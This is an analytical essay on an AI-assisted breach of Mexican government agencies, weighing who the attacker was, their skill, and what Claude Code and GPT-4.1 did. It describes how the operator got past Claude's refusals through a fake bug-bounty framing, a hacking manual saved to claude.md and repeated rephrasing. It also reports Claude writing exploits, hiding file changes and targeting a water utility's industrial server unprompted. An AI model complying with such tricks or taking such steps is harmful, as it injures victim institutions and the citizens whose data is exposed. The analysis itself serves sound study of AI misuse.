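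The link from the breach to the Mexican Mafia holds only if the operator still controlled Oasis's server on 27 February, the web name set up there belonged to the people whose files CloudSEK found, and CloudSEK identified those people correctly. If the first two conditions together have an 80 percent chance of being true, and "medium confidence" in the third means 60 percent, the chance that all three are true is just under half. Both numbers are guesses, and the group's past behaviour is a reason to lower the estimate. The Mexican Mafia advertised its thefts on a hacker forum and once defaced a state government's website to prove that it had been inside, whereas the operator in this breach is not known to have advertised anything.

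If the chain holds, the claim about one person is weaker but could still be true. One member of a group could have run every Claude session, but that member would have had the group's tools, contacts and experience, which most readers don't imagine when they hear about a lone hacker with a chatbot.

The evidence of the attacker's language is stronger than the evidence of their identity. CloudSEK bases its view of the attacker's regional focus partly on Spanish search patterns in scripts that search for passwords, but anyone searching Mexican computers would need those patterns. The prompts are better evidence, because someone more comfortable in another language would have had little reason to write to Claude in Spanish. They suggest that the attacker was a Spanish speaker, though not necessarily a Mexican.

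News outlets do not appear to have reported an arrest by early December 2026. A later case could be confused with the government breach. Tribuna's *Una red vinculada a México usó Claude y Grok en ciberataques* (2026) covers a report by the company Straiker on CyberCartel, a group that attacked more than 400 Latin American banks and may have links to Mexico. The country and the use of Claude are the only evident connections between the two cases.

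### Whether the attacker wanted money

Check Point calls the attacker "financially motivated", and decent circumstantial evidence supports this. The forgery system that SOCRadar describes is hard to explain unless the operator meant to use or sell the tax certificates. Gambit Security thought the attackers might have wanted government identities, and hidden access to government systems, to create fraudulent identities. The attacker CloudSEK describes also stole keys to an online shopping platform and tampered with purchasing systems, but this supports a financial motive here only if the two attackers are the same.

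Direct evidence of a financial motive is missing. None of the companies that examined the files has reported a ransom demand, a sale or a payment. Other motives also fit some of the facts. Hayadan describes the attackers as activists. CloudSEK records that the Mexican Mafia presented its theft from a court in Oaxaca as a protest against the neglect of indigenous communities, but also offered other stolen data for between $400 and $2,000. The breach was probably financially motivated.

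A foreign government is the least likely culprit. Engadget's *Hacker used Anthropic's Claude chatbot to attack multiple government agencies in Mexico* cites Bloomberg's story and reports that Gambit had suggested the attackers were possibly tied to a foreign government. But in the version of that story in Claims Journal, the researchers did not believe they were. Gambit twice rules out a nation state in its own post, so Engadget is almost certainly wrong.

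### The Chronus leak

In late January 2026, while the breach was still under way, a group calling itself Chronus published 2.3 terabytes of data from Mexican institutions. Salles Sainz Grant Thornton's *Ciberataque filtró datos de instituciones federales, estatales y partidistas en México* (2026), a statement from a Mexican accounting and consulting firm, puts the number of people affected at 36 million or slightly more. The tax authority was a victim both in this leak and in Gambit's case, which raises the question of whether Chronus was releasing data the operator had stolen.

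Apart from the timing and the tax authority, very little suggests this. The Chronus leak was about fifteen times as large as the 150 gigabytes in Gambit's case, and more than three-quarters of it came from a single register of people covered by a public health scheme. Its other victims included the social security institute, the education ministry and the governing party, Morena, none of which is among Gambit's nine agencies. Chronus also wanted attention, while the operator kept quiet. The consulting firm's account of the leak doesn't mention AI. No published evidence suggests that the operator sold or gave some tax records to Chronus, though that is possible.

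The leak makes the official statements from that winter harder to interpret. The federal digital agency acknowledged that someone had misused valid usernames and passwords, but Salles Sainz Grant Thornton reports that admission as an explanation of the Chronus leak. It therefore can't count as evidence about the attack with Claude, though it could be mistaken for partial confirmation of Gambit's findings.

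## How skilled the operator was

In one article, Miranda described the operator as "a relatively unskilled hacker", credited them with "intermediate knowledge of cybersecurity" and advanced use of AI tools, and saw "a striking lack of technical literacy" in one of the prompts. These descriptions conflict less than they seem to, because breaking into a network takes several abilities and a person can have some without the others.

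Four abilities matter here. The first is programming, including fixing code when it fails. The second is knowing how particular systems work, such as an Oracle database or a Windows staff directory. The third is planning, which means choosing targets, preparing tools and keeping a long campaign organised. The fourth is staying hidden from the victims, security researchers and the police.

Gambit had the best view of the operator, but the comments journalists quote from it don't rate the operator's skill. Miranda quotes Gambit describing the breach as "a hybrid, human-directed operation", which concerns who was in charge. Curtis Simpson of Gambit told Bloomberg, in a story carried by Claims Journal, that the AI's reports specified for the operator "exactly which internal targets to attack next". That suggests the operator relied heavily on AI, but not that they would have failed without it.

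### Who wrote the tools

The recovered tools include some 400 scripts and a 17,550-line program, which Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions of Mexican* names as BACKUPOSINT.py. Dragos examined the program and concluded that Claude had written all of it and even chosen its full name, "BACKUPOSINT v9.0 APEX PREDATOR", so its length does not show that the operator was a very capable programmer. Its 49 modules, for jobs such as collecting passwords, searching databases and gaining higher privileges on a machine, all use publicly available techniques.

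Trend Micro came to a similar but more cautious view of another tool, a backdoor called implante_http. A backdoor is a program that keeps open a way into a compromised machine. The code contained emoji, very thorough error handling, and long comments explaining what had changed since the previous version, all typical of AI-written code. These clues are weaker evidence than a conversation log, because a programmer can write code and then ask an AI to tidy it up.

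So the operator deserves little credit for the code, but may still have been able to write it. Many professional programmers now have AI write most of their code, and an expert intruder would have had an extra reason to do so. Trend Micro points out that scripts generated on the spot differ each time, so security software that looks for known hacking tools is less likely to catch them.

A beginner using Claude Code would probably have left much the same tools as an expert using it. The big program's 17,550 lines don't indicate skill, since AI produces long programs easily. An experienced programmer would usually have split them into several files, so the single file is a faint sign that nobody with professional habits was looking after the code. But a thief who needs a tool for a few weeks has no reason to keep it tidy.

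It would be more useful to know who diagnosed the problem when a tool failed. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*, a news story about Dragos's findings, describes Claude refining the program in response to "the attacker's feedback". Dragos writes of "operational feedback", meaning what had worked and what hadn't. An operator who gives feedback may be diagnosing faults in the code, but operational feedback could be just an error message, which Claude Code can read and act on without help. Dragos's wording deserves more weight because it did the analysis, and that wording leaves the operator's part in the repairs unclear.

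### Programming

The prompt that struck Miranda as technically illiterate began "Make a Python or something like that…". The operator wanted a simple web application for looking up taxpayers in SAT's data. The request does sound like a beginner's, because it is vague about what to build and how, and no English-speaking programmer would ask for "a Python".

The operator wrote to Claude in Spanish, though, so the English is presumably a translation, and the odd phrase could be a literal rendering of casual shorthand for a Python script. Experienced programmers also write carelessly to AI systems, because careful wording often gains them nothing. Someone who has built many small lookup pages may not mind which language Claude uses for the next one. The prompt is also only one of more than a thousand, and Miranda presumably quoted it because it was striking.

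A question any programmer could answer, such as how to run a Python file, would be much better evidence of ignorance. The few prompts that Miranda and Claims Journal quote include no such question.

There are also some small signs of competence. According to Trend Micro, the operator told the AI to package the backdoor with PyInstaller, which bundles a Python program with everything it needs to run, so that it works on servers without Python installed. Someone who asks for that has probably run into the problem of missing Python before, unless Claude raised it first. The operator also used GPT-4.1 through a custom program, whereas a complete beginner would more likely have pasted text into the ChatGPT website. But Claude could have written that program.

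An amateur could have done all the programming in the public evidence, because the operator may not have had to write any of it alone. The record is less informative about programming than about the operator's other abilities, and any guess based only on the finished code, including mine, would be unreliable.

### Knowledge of particular systems

When Claude ran into problems or lacked information, the operator turned to OpenAI's models. Claims Journal reports that the operator asked how to move through a network, which credentials opened certain systems, and how likely the victims were to notice. Someone who had never broken into a network before could have asked these questions.

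However, "how do I move through this network?" can be a request for a basic lesson or a question about one particular network. Even the most experienced hacker wouldn't know on arrival which of SAT's 305 servers accepted which password. SOCRadar reports that the operator's program sent GPT-4.1 details of those servers' running processes, open ports and configurations, along with credentials and SSH keys (files that let someone log in to another machine without a password). Given this material, many of the model's answers must have been about SAT's own machines. Needing those answers shows only that the operator was an outsider.

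The operator seems to have understood how intrusions generally work. In the usual sequence Trend Micro describes, the operator ran a scanner to find flaws in an internet-facing server, then planted a web shell, a small page on that server that passes on an attacker's commands. The operator then had Claude Code use the web shell to install the tunnelling tool Chisel. The tunnel let Claude Code log in to machines deeper in the network that had no direct connection to the internet.

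Claude could have explained each of these steps, but in Trend Micro's account, the operator gave the agent access and told it what to build on top. The operator also connected the agent to Shodan, a search engine for machines exposed to the internet, and VulDB, a database of known software flaws. Both are familiar to security professionals and hackers but to few other people.

Trend Micro also lists the tasks that the operator gave the agent. They range from exploiting well-known Linux flaws to an attack called PetitPotam, which tricks a Windows server into sending its login data to the attacker. The list doesn't include the prompts, so we can't tell from it whether the operator asked for PetitPotam by name, which would show real knowledge of Windows networks, or just asked for administrator rights, which would show only that the operator knew what access to seek.

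The operator clearly knew very little about industrial control systems. Dragos found no sign of meaningful knowledge of them in the attack on the Monterrey water utility, where Claude identified the relevant server without being asked to look for one. Most people who break into office networks would also lack this knowledge, so its absence is weak evidence that the operator was an amateur.

The operator may also have been weak on Windows. The attackers whom Unit 42 watched in April struggled to copy Windows password files, a routine step that hacking guides cover. If the same person was behind both attacks, they had either not learned this in the months since December or had been relying on an AI to do it. But little more than a server address connects the two cases, so this is weak evidence of the operator's skill level.

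The operator probably had a working knowledge of how to break into networks but a patchy knowledge of the particular systems inside them. AI would have filled many of those gaps, and so substituted for skill in a limited way.

### Planning

The operator's weeks of preparation, with prewritten prompts and pre-approved commands, look more like the work of a practised attacker.

Getting past Claude's refusals also took preparation. The operator first presented the attack on SAT as a bug bounty, in which an organisation pays outsiders to report flaws. Claude objected to the rules about deleting logs and command history, and asked for verification. Three minutes later, according to Miranda, the operator wrote "Could you add this to claude.md" and attached a cheat sheet for penetration testing, which is hacking that companies authorise and pay for. Claude Code reads a file of that name at the start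 of every session, so the instructions stayed in force.

Hackread describes a 1,084-line hacking manual, supplied on the same day, that includes instructions for hiding tracks. It is almost certainly the same document. The operator could not have typed it in three minutes, so they must have had it ready or known where to get it.

The operator may not have written the manual. Long lists of hacking commands circulate freely online, and students use them to prepare for security exams. By late 2025, a chatbot could also have produced one. The manual suggests that the operator had at least a student's familiarity with penetration testing, which is well short of expertise.

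The trick with the file required more knowledge of Claude Code than of hacking. Anyone who used the product daily at an ordinary software job would have known what the file did. Miranda's phrase about advanced use of AI tools describes this ability well. The ability is easy to mistake for hacking skill because here it got the operator past an obstacle that hacking skill would also have overcome.

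Joining the two AI systems, so that each worked on what the other had found, is better evidence of planning. Claude could have written the connecting program quickly, but somebody had to notice that reading the data was slowing the attack and that a second model could do it in the background. An AI might have suggested this too, but AI suggestions seem less likely to explain the whole campaign, in which the operator kept separate notes on each victim, got around repeated refusals and carried on for seven weeks.

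The operator also took steps to keep their access. Trend Micro found that on some servers the agent set up scheduled jobs to keep the backdoor running and added the operator's own login key. Such a key often lets an attacker back in even after the victim changes its passwords. These methods are standard and work longest where nobody is checking, so the weeks of access reflect the victims' monitoring as well as the operator's skill.

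Some other details are weak evidence of the operator's skill or lack of it. The attacker may have rented the server, but anyone with a few dollars and an email address can do that. Simpson thought the operator chose some victims opportunistically, which experienced criminals also do. Miranda reports that the operator failed to forge the digital seal on the fake tax certificates, so a proper check of the seal would have exposed the fakes. But a properly designed seal can't be forged without the tax authority's secret key, so an expert without the key would have failed too.

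The evidence on planning fairly clearly favours a competent operator. The alternative is an unusually patient and well-organised amateur, but "amateur" becomes less accurate the more patience and organisation we attribute to the operator.

### Staying hidden

The operator's worst mistake was leaving the Claude conversations exposed, which Expert Insights fairly calls a significant oversight. Trend Micro says its copy was exposed because the attacker's server had badly configured security settings. Using commercial AI accounts was also a risk, because the companies that run them can examine customers' activity. A more careful attacker might have run a less capable model on their own hardware.

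The operator was more careful inside the victims' networks. The rules about logs and command history show that the operator had some idea of what an investigator would look for, even if the rules came from a manual. The operator had the agent check servers for antivirus and similar monitoring software, and asked OpenAI's models about the risk of detection. Trend Micro also reports that the agent renamed the backdoor file, a common way to make such a file look harmless.

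Even so, the operator claimed to be a bug bounty hunter, then spoiled that cover story by asking the assistant to destroy evidence. Legitimate hunters document what they do. A professional would have known this, but might have forgotten it while trying not to get caught.

People who are good at breaking into computers can fail to secure their own, so the exposed server is limited evidence about the operator's general skill. Unit 42 saw similar mistakes in the later Mexican attacks and in a Brazilian campaign, and attributed them to "less skilled and experienced actors" who use AI to speed up their attacks and then fail to protect their own servers. But CloudSEK judged the attacker it studied to be capable despite the open directory, partly because the attacker had modified a stock of exploits to avoid crashing the target and cracked stolen passwords on their own machines.

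Researchers who search the internet for exposed servers will find only attackers who have exposed their servers. This selection effect guarantees much of any finding that AI-assisted attackers are careless. The operator in the Mexican case did carelessly leave the files open, but that mistake can't show whether AI-assisted attackers are more careless than others.

The case that the operator was an amateur is strongest when it comes to hiding. The operator hid reasonably well from the victims but badly from researchers. They may still have hidden their identity well, since nobody has publicly named them, but the police could know more than they have announced.

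### Amateur or competent

An amateur operator could explain nearly all of this evidence. On this account, a curious person with some experience of Claude Code spent November reading about hacking, downloaded a manual, and kept prompting Claude until it cooperated. Claude would then have chosen the techniques and written the tools, while GPT-4.1 explained what was on the servers, and the victims' defences were poor enough for this to work. The exposed server is also what one would expect from an amateur, because it was the part of the operation that nobody had asked the AI to check. Dragos's finding that the techniques were well known and unsophisticated fits too.

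The evidence hardest to reconcile with this account is Gambit's finding, reported by Cybersecurity Dive, that the attacker got into several of the victims by manual methods. In *Claude Jailbroken To Attack Mexican Government Agencies*, the security company CovertSwarm also infers from early press reports that the operator first gained access by conventional means and brought in AI afterward. That inference adds little to Gambit's finding, which is based on the files themselves.

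"Manual" could mean running a free scanner and following published instructions, or logging in with a password bought from someone else. The operator might also have had advice from a chatbot whose logs nobody recovered. But each of these explanations has to hold for several victims, and a person who can get into several government networks with a scanner and published instructions already has the basic skill that the amateur is supposed to lack.

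The second problem with the case for an amateur is how the operator supervised the AI. Trend Micro found that the operator used the agent mainly as an assistant, and interrupted and corrected it when it went in an unwanted direction. A complete beginner would have found it hard to tell a mistake from a clever approach. Some of the corrections may have been only about aims, such as an order to leave one server alone and go after the taxpayer data, which takes no technical knowledge. The published descriptions don't separate these from corrections about technique, but if many were about technique, the case for an amateur would be very weak.

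There is also little reason to think the operator was an elite hacker. Trend Micro saw the attacker give up on some well-defended targets because the agent couldn't find a way to move further into the network. A top specialist might have found a way, though there may not have been one. Dragos saw no new techniques, but even a specialist wouldn't use a new technique on a server that an old one could open.

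The operator probably had something close to what Miranda calls "intermediate knowledge of cybersecurity". There is a roughly 80 percent chance, by judgment rather than calculation, that the operator had broken into networks before, with or without permission. The premise that the operator had "little hacking skill" is therefore probably false, and if so, the strong claim fails, at least for this breach. The breach still supports the narrower claim that help from AI lets a moderately skilled intruder attempt things that used to require more skill. This operator may well have been unable to write these tools or make sense of hundreds of unfamiliar servers alone.

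## Which work the AI did and which the human did

The premise that AI did the specialist work can mean that AI carried out the technical tasks, or that it also chose them. Claude Code and GPT-4.1 clearly carried out a large share of the tasks. It is harder to tell who chose them, and the most quoted figure about the AI's role, 75 percent, doesn't measure that.

### Two AI systems with different jobs

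The operator used Claude Code interactively on the victims' live systems. The operator typed a request, and Claude ran commands, read the results and ran more before the operator replied. According to Check Point Research, Claude extended the operator's access, wrote exploits, built chains of tunnels, mapped networks and gained higher privileges.

The operator used GPT-4.1 to analyze data. A Python program collected the data from servers that the operator had already breached and sent it to the model, which returned structured reports in Spanish. The operator used these reports to set tasks for new Claude sessions, which could give access to more servers and so provide more data for GPT-4.1.

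Hackread and Live Science both say the program that fed data to GPT-4.1 was the 17,550-line tool, which Dragos says Claude wrote. But Dragos's list of the tool's functions doesn't mention OpenAI, so the journalists may have mistaken two programs for one.

Early news stories disagree about which system wrote the reports because of an ambiguous quotation. Curtis Simpson of Gambit told Bloomberg that "it produced thousands of detailed reports" containing "ready-to-execute plans". In the version that Claims Journal carried, the quotation follows a paragraph about ChatGPT, but the story never identifies "it". Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems* replaced "it" with "ChatGPT". VentureBeat put the quotation right after a passage on Claude, which suggests that Claude wrote the reports, and CovertSwarm explicitly credits Claude.

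GPT-4.1 produced the "thousands" of reports that Simpson describes. Gambit's technical report, as quoted by Hackread, lists "2,597 structured intelligence reports generated by OpenAI". Claude probably wrote some plans too, since Dragos credits it with planning the intrusion.

This makes it harder to accept OpenAI's statement that its tools refused to help the attacker. A document listing the next machine to attack and the password to use is much harder to mistake for office work than a summary of a server's settings. Simpson may have been describing the most alarming reports rather than typical ones. The operator may also have made each request look harmless. Check Point Research notes that more advanced attackers split their work into small requests that each look less risky, though it doesn't say that this operator did so with GPT-4.1.

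### What the counts measure

Gambit counted 5,317 commands executed by Claude and 1,088 prompts in 34 sessions on live victim systems. That is about five commands per prompt.

The most informative of these averages is the 32 prompts per session, because it suggests that the operator probably stepped in often during a typical session. If the operator had given Claude a goal and left it to run, a session would have had one or two prompts and hundreds of commands. A few of the 34 sessions may have looked like that. The averages don't show how much each prompt or command contributed. A prompt can be a detailed correction or just "go on", and a command can list the files in a folder or copy a whole database.

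The 2,597 reports cover 305 servers, an average of about 8.5 per server, so the total doesn't measure the number of separate discoveries. SOCRadar gives no breakdown of the reports. GPT-4.1 may have written separate ones on each server's running programs, network connections and stored passwords, or the operator may have rerun the analysis as more data came in.

The operator probably did not read all the reports, which would have taken almost 90 hours at two minutes each. According to Live Science, the attackers fed the reports back to Claude, so Claude may well have been their main reader. The operator probably sometimes read a report and picked a server, and sometimes handed Claude a stack of unread reports and told it to continue. In the second case, the operator left most of the choice of server to the two models.

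### What the 75 percent figure leaves out

According to SOCRadar, Claude Code generated around 75 percent of the remote commands. The total is presumably every remote command that Gambit could find, including those the operator typed or ran with other tools. The figure doesn't cover the November preparation, the choice of victims, the arguments with Claude, the rented servers or GPT-4.1's analysis.

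Some reports describe the 75 percent figure too broadly. Live Science refers to "remote hack activity", which sounds like the whole attack. Expert Insights attributes the figure to "AI-assisted workflows", which could include GPT-4.1 and scripts the operator ran by hand.

SOCRadar doesn't say that the 5,317 commands are the 75 percent, and Gambit may have counted the two figures differently. If the 5,317 are the 75 percent, the total would be about 7,100 commands, with about 1,800 from other sources.

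The count probably misses some commands that the operator ran outside Claude Code, which would make Claude's share look too large. Claude Code saves a transcript of each session on its user's machine, but commands that a person types into an ordinary terminal leave a patchier record, and this operator wanted to delete command histories. If the operator ran twice as many commands outside Claude Code as Gambit could find, Claude's share would fall from 75 to 60 percent. The victims' own logs might not help much in correcting the count, because Check Point Research finds that commands run by AI look very much like those of a skilled human.

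Even a perfect count of commands would be a poor measure of skill. An expert who already knows where a file is needs one command to open it, while an agent that has to search for it may need ten. By this measure, the agent would have done ten-elevenths of the work. The AI's failed attempts also raise its share, since their commands are counted too.

The figure also doesn't measure decisions. If the operator told Claude to abandon one server and go after the taxpayer data, that prompt could determine the next hundred commands, all of which would count as Claude's.

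The measure can also understate what the AI did. Gambit recovered 301 scripts in Bash, the command language of Linux systems, and 113 in Python, for jobs such as managing tunnels, trying passwords and extracting data. If Claude wrote a script with fifty steps and the operator started it by hand, that might count as one human command. So the AI's share of the technical work could be well above or below 75 percent, though the figure is still good evidence that Claude ran a large part of the attack on live systems.

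### Forty minutes at the tax authority

The most detailed published episode is the break-in at SAT, the tax authority, on 27 December. Claude at first objected to the operator's rules, but by Miranda's account the operator had Claude save the hacking manual three minutes after giving it those rules.

According to SOCRadar, the operator had code running on a live government server about 40 minutes after Claude first refused. Gambit Security's February post instead gives 40 minutes as the time it took to get past the guardrails. SOCRadar's version is probably the better one because it follows the fuller April report. If Miranda's timing is also right, the operator spent only a small part of the 40 minutes persuading Claude and most of it breaking in.

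During the break-in, Claude helped scan SAT's public-facing systems, then wrote and repaired the exploit code. A log published by Gambit shows Claude editing scripts eight times in seven minutes, about once every 53 seconds. A person can approve a change in that time, but would find it much harder to read an error message, work out the cause and explain the solution to someone else eight times in a row. So Claude probably diagnosed these faults itself, though it is unclear who diagnosed the faults in the 17,550-line program.

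The operator had also given up some control in advance. Claude Code normally asks its user for permission before it runs a command that could change something, but users can approve whole classes of commands beforehand. SOCRadar reports that the operator had set up such approvals before the first attack. Without them, a person would have had to approve many of the steps individually, and the AI would have had to wait each time.

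Claude made eight edits in seven minutes because it kept getting something wrong. It succeeded by retrying quickly, which works well when a server returns an error after each failed attempt and nobody is monitoring it. Gambit presumably chose to publish this log because it was striking, so most of the campaign may have gone more slowly.

Claude's exploits used flaws that other people had already found and described. Gambit found 20 exploit scripts for 20 entries in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known software flaws. Claude adapted that knowledge to a particular server, which is specialist work but much easier than finding an unknown flaw.

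### Steps the operator didn't ask for

Claude seems to have played a larger part in two later episodes. In one, according to SOCRadar, Claude found that it could edit a file controlling a server's scheduled tasks. It proposed several ways to exploit this, changed a script that the server ran automatically, and reset the file dates to make the change harder to notice. The operator ended up with root access, or full control of the server.

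SOCRadar doesn't name the victim, but it was probably the Mexico City civil registry, since Hackread describes a similar scheduled-task trick there. Claude found the opening and worked out the options. The word "options" suggests the operator chose among them, though the operator may have just told Claude to go ahead.

Check Point Research adds that once the operator had root access on a civil registry server, Claude took further steps without a prompt. It extracted the file in which Linux stores scrambled passwords and changed file dates to hide the intrusion. Check Point Research says these steps were consistent with a manual the operator had supplied weeks before, possibly as early as the start of the campaign. Claude showed little initiative here, because it was applying the operator's standing instructions to a new machine.

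The attack on the Monterrey water utility is a better example of an AI choosing a target. The operator asked Claude to gather information about the utility's office network. Claude found and identified a server that linked the office computers to the industrial equipment, and classed it as a valuable target. Dragos found no sign that the operator had been interested in industrial systems before that. Claude then read the manufacturer's documentation, made lists of likely passwords from factory defaults and details about the utility, and ran a large automated attack on the login page.

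Every password failed, and Dragos saw no further evidence of a breach of the industrial systems. So the attack failed in the clearest case of Claude contributing both the idea and the specialist knowledge. This is only one case, and the failure may have had more to do with the utility's password than with Claude's judgment, which was correct within its limits. But it shows that an AI's decisions can matter even when they don't appear in any count of successes.

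Dragos describes the analysis as Claude's own but doesn't say who ordered the attack on the login page, so it is unclear whether the operator approved it. Even if they did, they were accepting a suggestion they probably would not have thought of.

### The false tax certificates

The scheme to forge tax certificates began when the operator made a vague request for a small program to look up taxpayers. Claude turned that request into the lookup service inside SAT's systems. The operator then used the service to develop a script that filled in official-looking certificates with real people's data.

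Miranda calls them tax status certificates, while Expert Insights calls them tax compliance certificates. In Mexico, a status certificate gives a taxpayer's identity number, address and tax category, and a compliance certificate shows whether the taxpayer is up to date with the tax authority. Miranda is probably right, because a lookup service for taxpayer data fits a status certificate better.

The operator evidently decided what the service was for. No published evidence suggests that Claude proposed forging anything, and someone interested in fraud would easily have thought of it. Claude did the difficult technical part, which was connecting to unfamiliar databases and getting consistent answers from them. Because the request was so vague, Claude must also have made most of the design choices, such as which programming tools to use and how to arrange the results.

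The forgery failed only at the digital seal, which the operator couldn't produce without SAT's secret key. The certificates would have failed an automated check of the seal, but according to Expert Insights they looked legitimate in manual checks, so they might have fooled a bank clerk or a landlord.

The operator may have looked for a way round this. The folder of SAT data that Oasis Security found has a name referring to seals, but Oasis doesn't say it contained a usable key.

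### Whether the operator was already inside

CovertSwarm suggested that the operator had broken in by conventional means before bringing in AI. If so, the AI's job was much easier, because an attacker already inside a network can give the AI real passwords, a map of the network and access to live machines, instead of having to find a way in with little information. CovertSwarm relied on the February accounts, which contained little about how the attack began.

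The fuller timeline contradicts this for SAT. Claude was involved from the first day of known intrusion activity, and it helped with the scanning and the exploit that let the attacker run code on a public-facing server. Oasis Security's findings suggest the same for the wider campaign. Claude wrote scripts to probe government websites from outside, code to attack their login pages through the databases behind them, and scripts to try large numbers of passwords. An attacker already inside would have had less use for these.

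But CovertSwarm was partly right about other victims, since Gambit found that the operator got into several of them manually. At those agencies, the operator may have used AI only after getting in. But the operator probably used AI from the start of the campaign, having already used Claude against SAT, so an attack typed by hand in January may have repeated something Claude explained in December.

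An earlier, unrecorded entry is still possible. The operator had been preparing since November and could have bought or guessed passwords in that time. This seems unlikely for SAT, because someone who already had access would have had little reason to spend half an hour attacking a public server. There is too little evidence to say whether it happened at the smaller agencies.

CovertSwarm also asked where the passwords in the reports came from, because a language model can't know them on its own. It guessed that the operator had collected them and passed them to the AI, or that the AI had generated likely ones. Both guesses were roughly right. The operator's Python program gathered passwords and login keys from breached servers and sent them to GPT-4.1, and Claude wrote lists of guesses at the water utility's passwords.

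The operator certainly carried out some of the plans in the reports, given how far the intrusion spread through SAT's network. But neither SOCRadar nor Hackread says how many of the 2,597 reports led to an attack. Many may have described servers that the operator never looked at again.

### Who made which decisions

The table shows how the work was divided. The entries on what to steal and on the forgery are partly inferred from what the operator asked for.

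| Part of the attack | Operator | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing victims | Chose SAT; set identity data as the aim | Claude answered questions about where else to find identities |
| Getting in | Entered several victims manually | Claude scanned and wrote exploits at SAT |
| Overcoming refusals | Supplied the cover story, the manual and new wording | – |
| Choosing machines inside a network | Set tasks for new Claude sessions | GPT-4.1 recommended machines and passwords; Claude singled out the industrial server |
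| Writing tools | Said what they should do | Claude wrote most of the code |
| Deciding what to steal | Asked for identities and passwords | Claude wrote scripts to copy the data |
| Forging certificates | Had the idea | Claude built the lookup service |
| Servers and accounts | Obtained them, and left files exposed | – |

The operator set the broad aims and the AI systems did much of the detailed work, but the division is less clear for decisions in between. Simpson said the operator asked Claude, "Where else can I find these identities?" The operator chose what to look for, but Claude's answer could determine which agency came next. If Claude named the civil registry, for example, it is hard to say whether Claude or the operator chose it.

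The prompts Oasis Security reproduces suggest that the operator at least asked for each stage. They include separate requests to analyse the internal infrastructure, explore the network, find services and access points, collect passwords and plan how to move to other machines. A manager with some technical knowledge would divide up a project in roughly this way. The operator could instead have asked for the taxpayer data and left Claude to choose the stages.

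The operator also had to get around Claude's refusals. In Gambit's report, quoted by Live Science, Eyal Sela writes that Claude resisted some requests throughout the campaign, asked for evidence of authorisation and declined to build certain tools. According to Hackread, the operator usually just rephrased the request. That takes persistence more than expertise, but the AI couldn't do it for the operator, and the attack would have stalled without it.

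Check Point writes in its blog post that the attacker ran "the entire operation" with AI handling the exploitation work, and calls AI "the operational core of the attack". SOCRadar, working from the same Gambit report, warns against treating the breach as "AI replacing traditional hacking" and says AI made existing methods faster and easier to scale.

These readings conflict less than they appear to. Check Point describes AI's role in the attack, and SOCRadar describes the kind of attack it was. Claude could be central to an attack that used only old techniques, and Check Point Research itself writes that the techniques "aren't new". But Check Point's word "entire" goes too far, because the operator broke into several victims' systems manually.

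SOCRadar understates the AI's contribution in one way. Its own article reports that the operator asked for explanations of unfamiliar systems and received technical guidance that kept the attack going. Those explanations did more than speed up the work. At the water utility, Claude supplied knowledge that the operator seems not to have had at all.

Gambit's phrase "a hybrid, human-directed operation", which Miranda quotes, is a better description than either. Unit 42 saw a similar division of work in the later attacks linked to the same server. AI supplied scripts to get around obstacles, while humans ran the infrastructure and failed to secure it.

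The premise that AI did the specialist work is therefore mostly true of the work after entry, such as writing tools, reading servers and gaining control of more machines, and partly true of the break-ins. It is false if "specialist work" includes directing the campaign, unless almost all of the operator's 1,088 prompts merely told Claude to continue. The quoted prompts did more than that. Without Claude, the operator could probably still have broken into some of the agencies, but it would have been much harder for one person to find the valuable data on hundreds of unfamiliar servers and build a working service on top of it.

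## Whether such work used to need a team

AI replaced a team here only if a breach like this used to need one. Check Point and several journalists assumed it did, but that assumption can be tested against earlier breaches and the leaked records of a criminal group.

The answer depends on what "replace a team" means. A writer might publish her own novel using software that edits the text, lays out the pages and draws the cover, jobs a publisher would have given to three people. Writers published their own books long before such software existed, so the result isn't new. But the software may save her two hundred hours, and if she can't draw, it gives her a cover she couldn't have made herself.

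The premise that such work used to need a team can likewise be about the result, the hours of labour or the range of expertise. If a lone hacker without AI once stole as much data as this operator did, one person could already get the result. But that hacker may have worked far longer or known far more than this operator.

### The jobs in a criminal team

Conti, a Russian-speaking group that encrypted companies' files and demanded money to unlock them, is probably the best-documented criminal team. In February 2022 someone leaked its internal chats in response to the Russian invasion of Ukraine. *Money Over Morals* (Gray, Cable and colleagues, 2023) analyses about 168,000 of the messages. In one of them, a manager called mango lists the staff and pay of the part of the group he ran: a main team of 52, 16 reverse engineers, 6 researchers, 4 people who gathered information from public sources,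 and a new team of 3. Pay for these 81 people totalled $146,294 a month, or about $1,800 each.

Check Point Research's *Leaks of Conti Ransomware Group* (2022) describes the jobs in more detail, and Krebs on Security (2022) lists much the same departments. The table compares each job with the Mexican breach. It also adds the job of gaining entry, which Gray and colleagues describe for ransomware groups in general.

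| Job | What it involved | Who did it in the Mexican breach |
|---|---|---|
| Access brokers | Getting into a network, or selling a way in | Claude Code and the operator at SAT; the operator by hand at several other agencies |
| Offensive team | Turning a first foothold into control of the network | Claude Code, under the operator's direction |
| Coders | Writing and maintaining malicious software | Mostly Claude Code |
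| Testers and crypters | Checking that security software missed the malware, and disguising it | Claude Code, in a small way |
| Reverse engineers | Taking programs apart to see how they work | Apparently nobody |
| Open-source researchers | Finding out how much a victim could pay | No close equivalent |
| System administrators | Running servers, domain names and accounts | The operator |
| Negotiators | Getting the victim to pay | Apparently nobody |
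| Managers and recruiters | Hiring, paying and assigning work | The operator assigned the work and had no staff to hire |

AI did much of the work of the coders and the offensive team, the jobs most people think of when they picture a team of hackers. But this doesn't mean it replaced 81 people, or even most of the departments.

Conti was so large mainly because it attacked so many victims. Check Point Research counted at least 700, and attacking that many requires something like a production line. The staff also had to be managed, and Gray and colleagues concluded that Conti's most important members were the managers who oversaw the work and approved the pay. Some of the work was divided to keep recruits from knowing what they were part of. The group's leader, known as Stern, wrote in one chat that a coder might work on a single module without understanding the whole project. A lone operator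 has no staff to recruit, pay or mislead, so much of what Conti's staff did was unnecessary in Mexico, with or without AI.

Conti's departments also overlapped. *Conti Hacker Who Built Malware and Attacked Victims Gets Four-Year Sentence* (Paganini, 2026) describes Oleksii Lytvynenko, a Ukrainian lawyer who developed malware for the group and took part in attacks. If a lawyer could do both jobs, having two departments doesn't show that the work needed two people.

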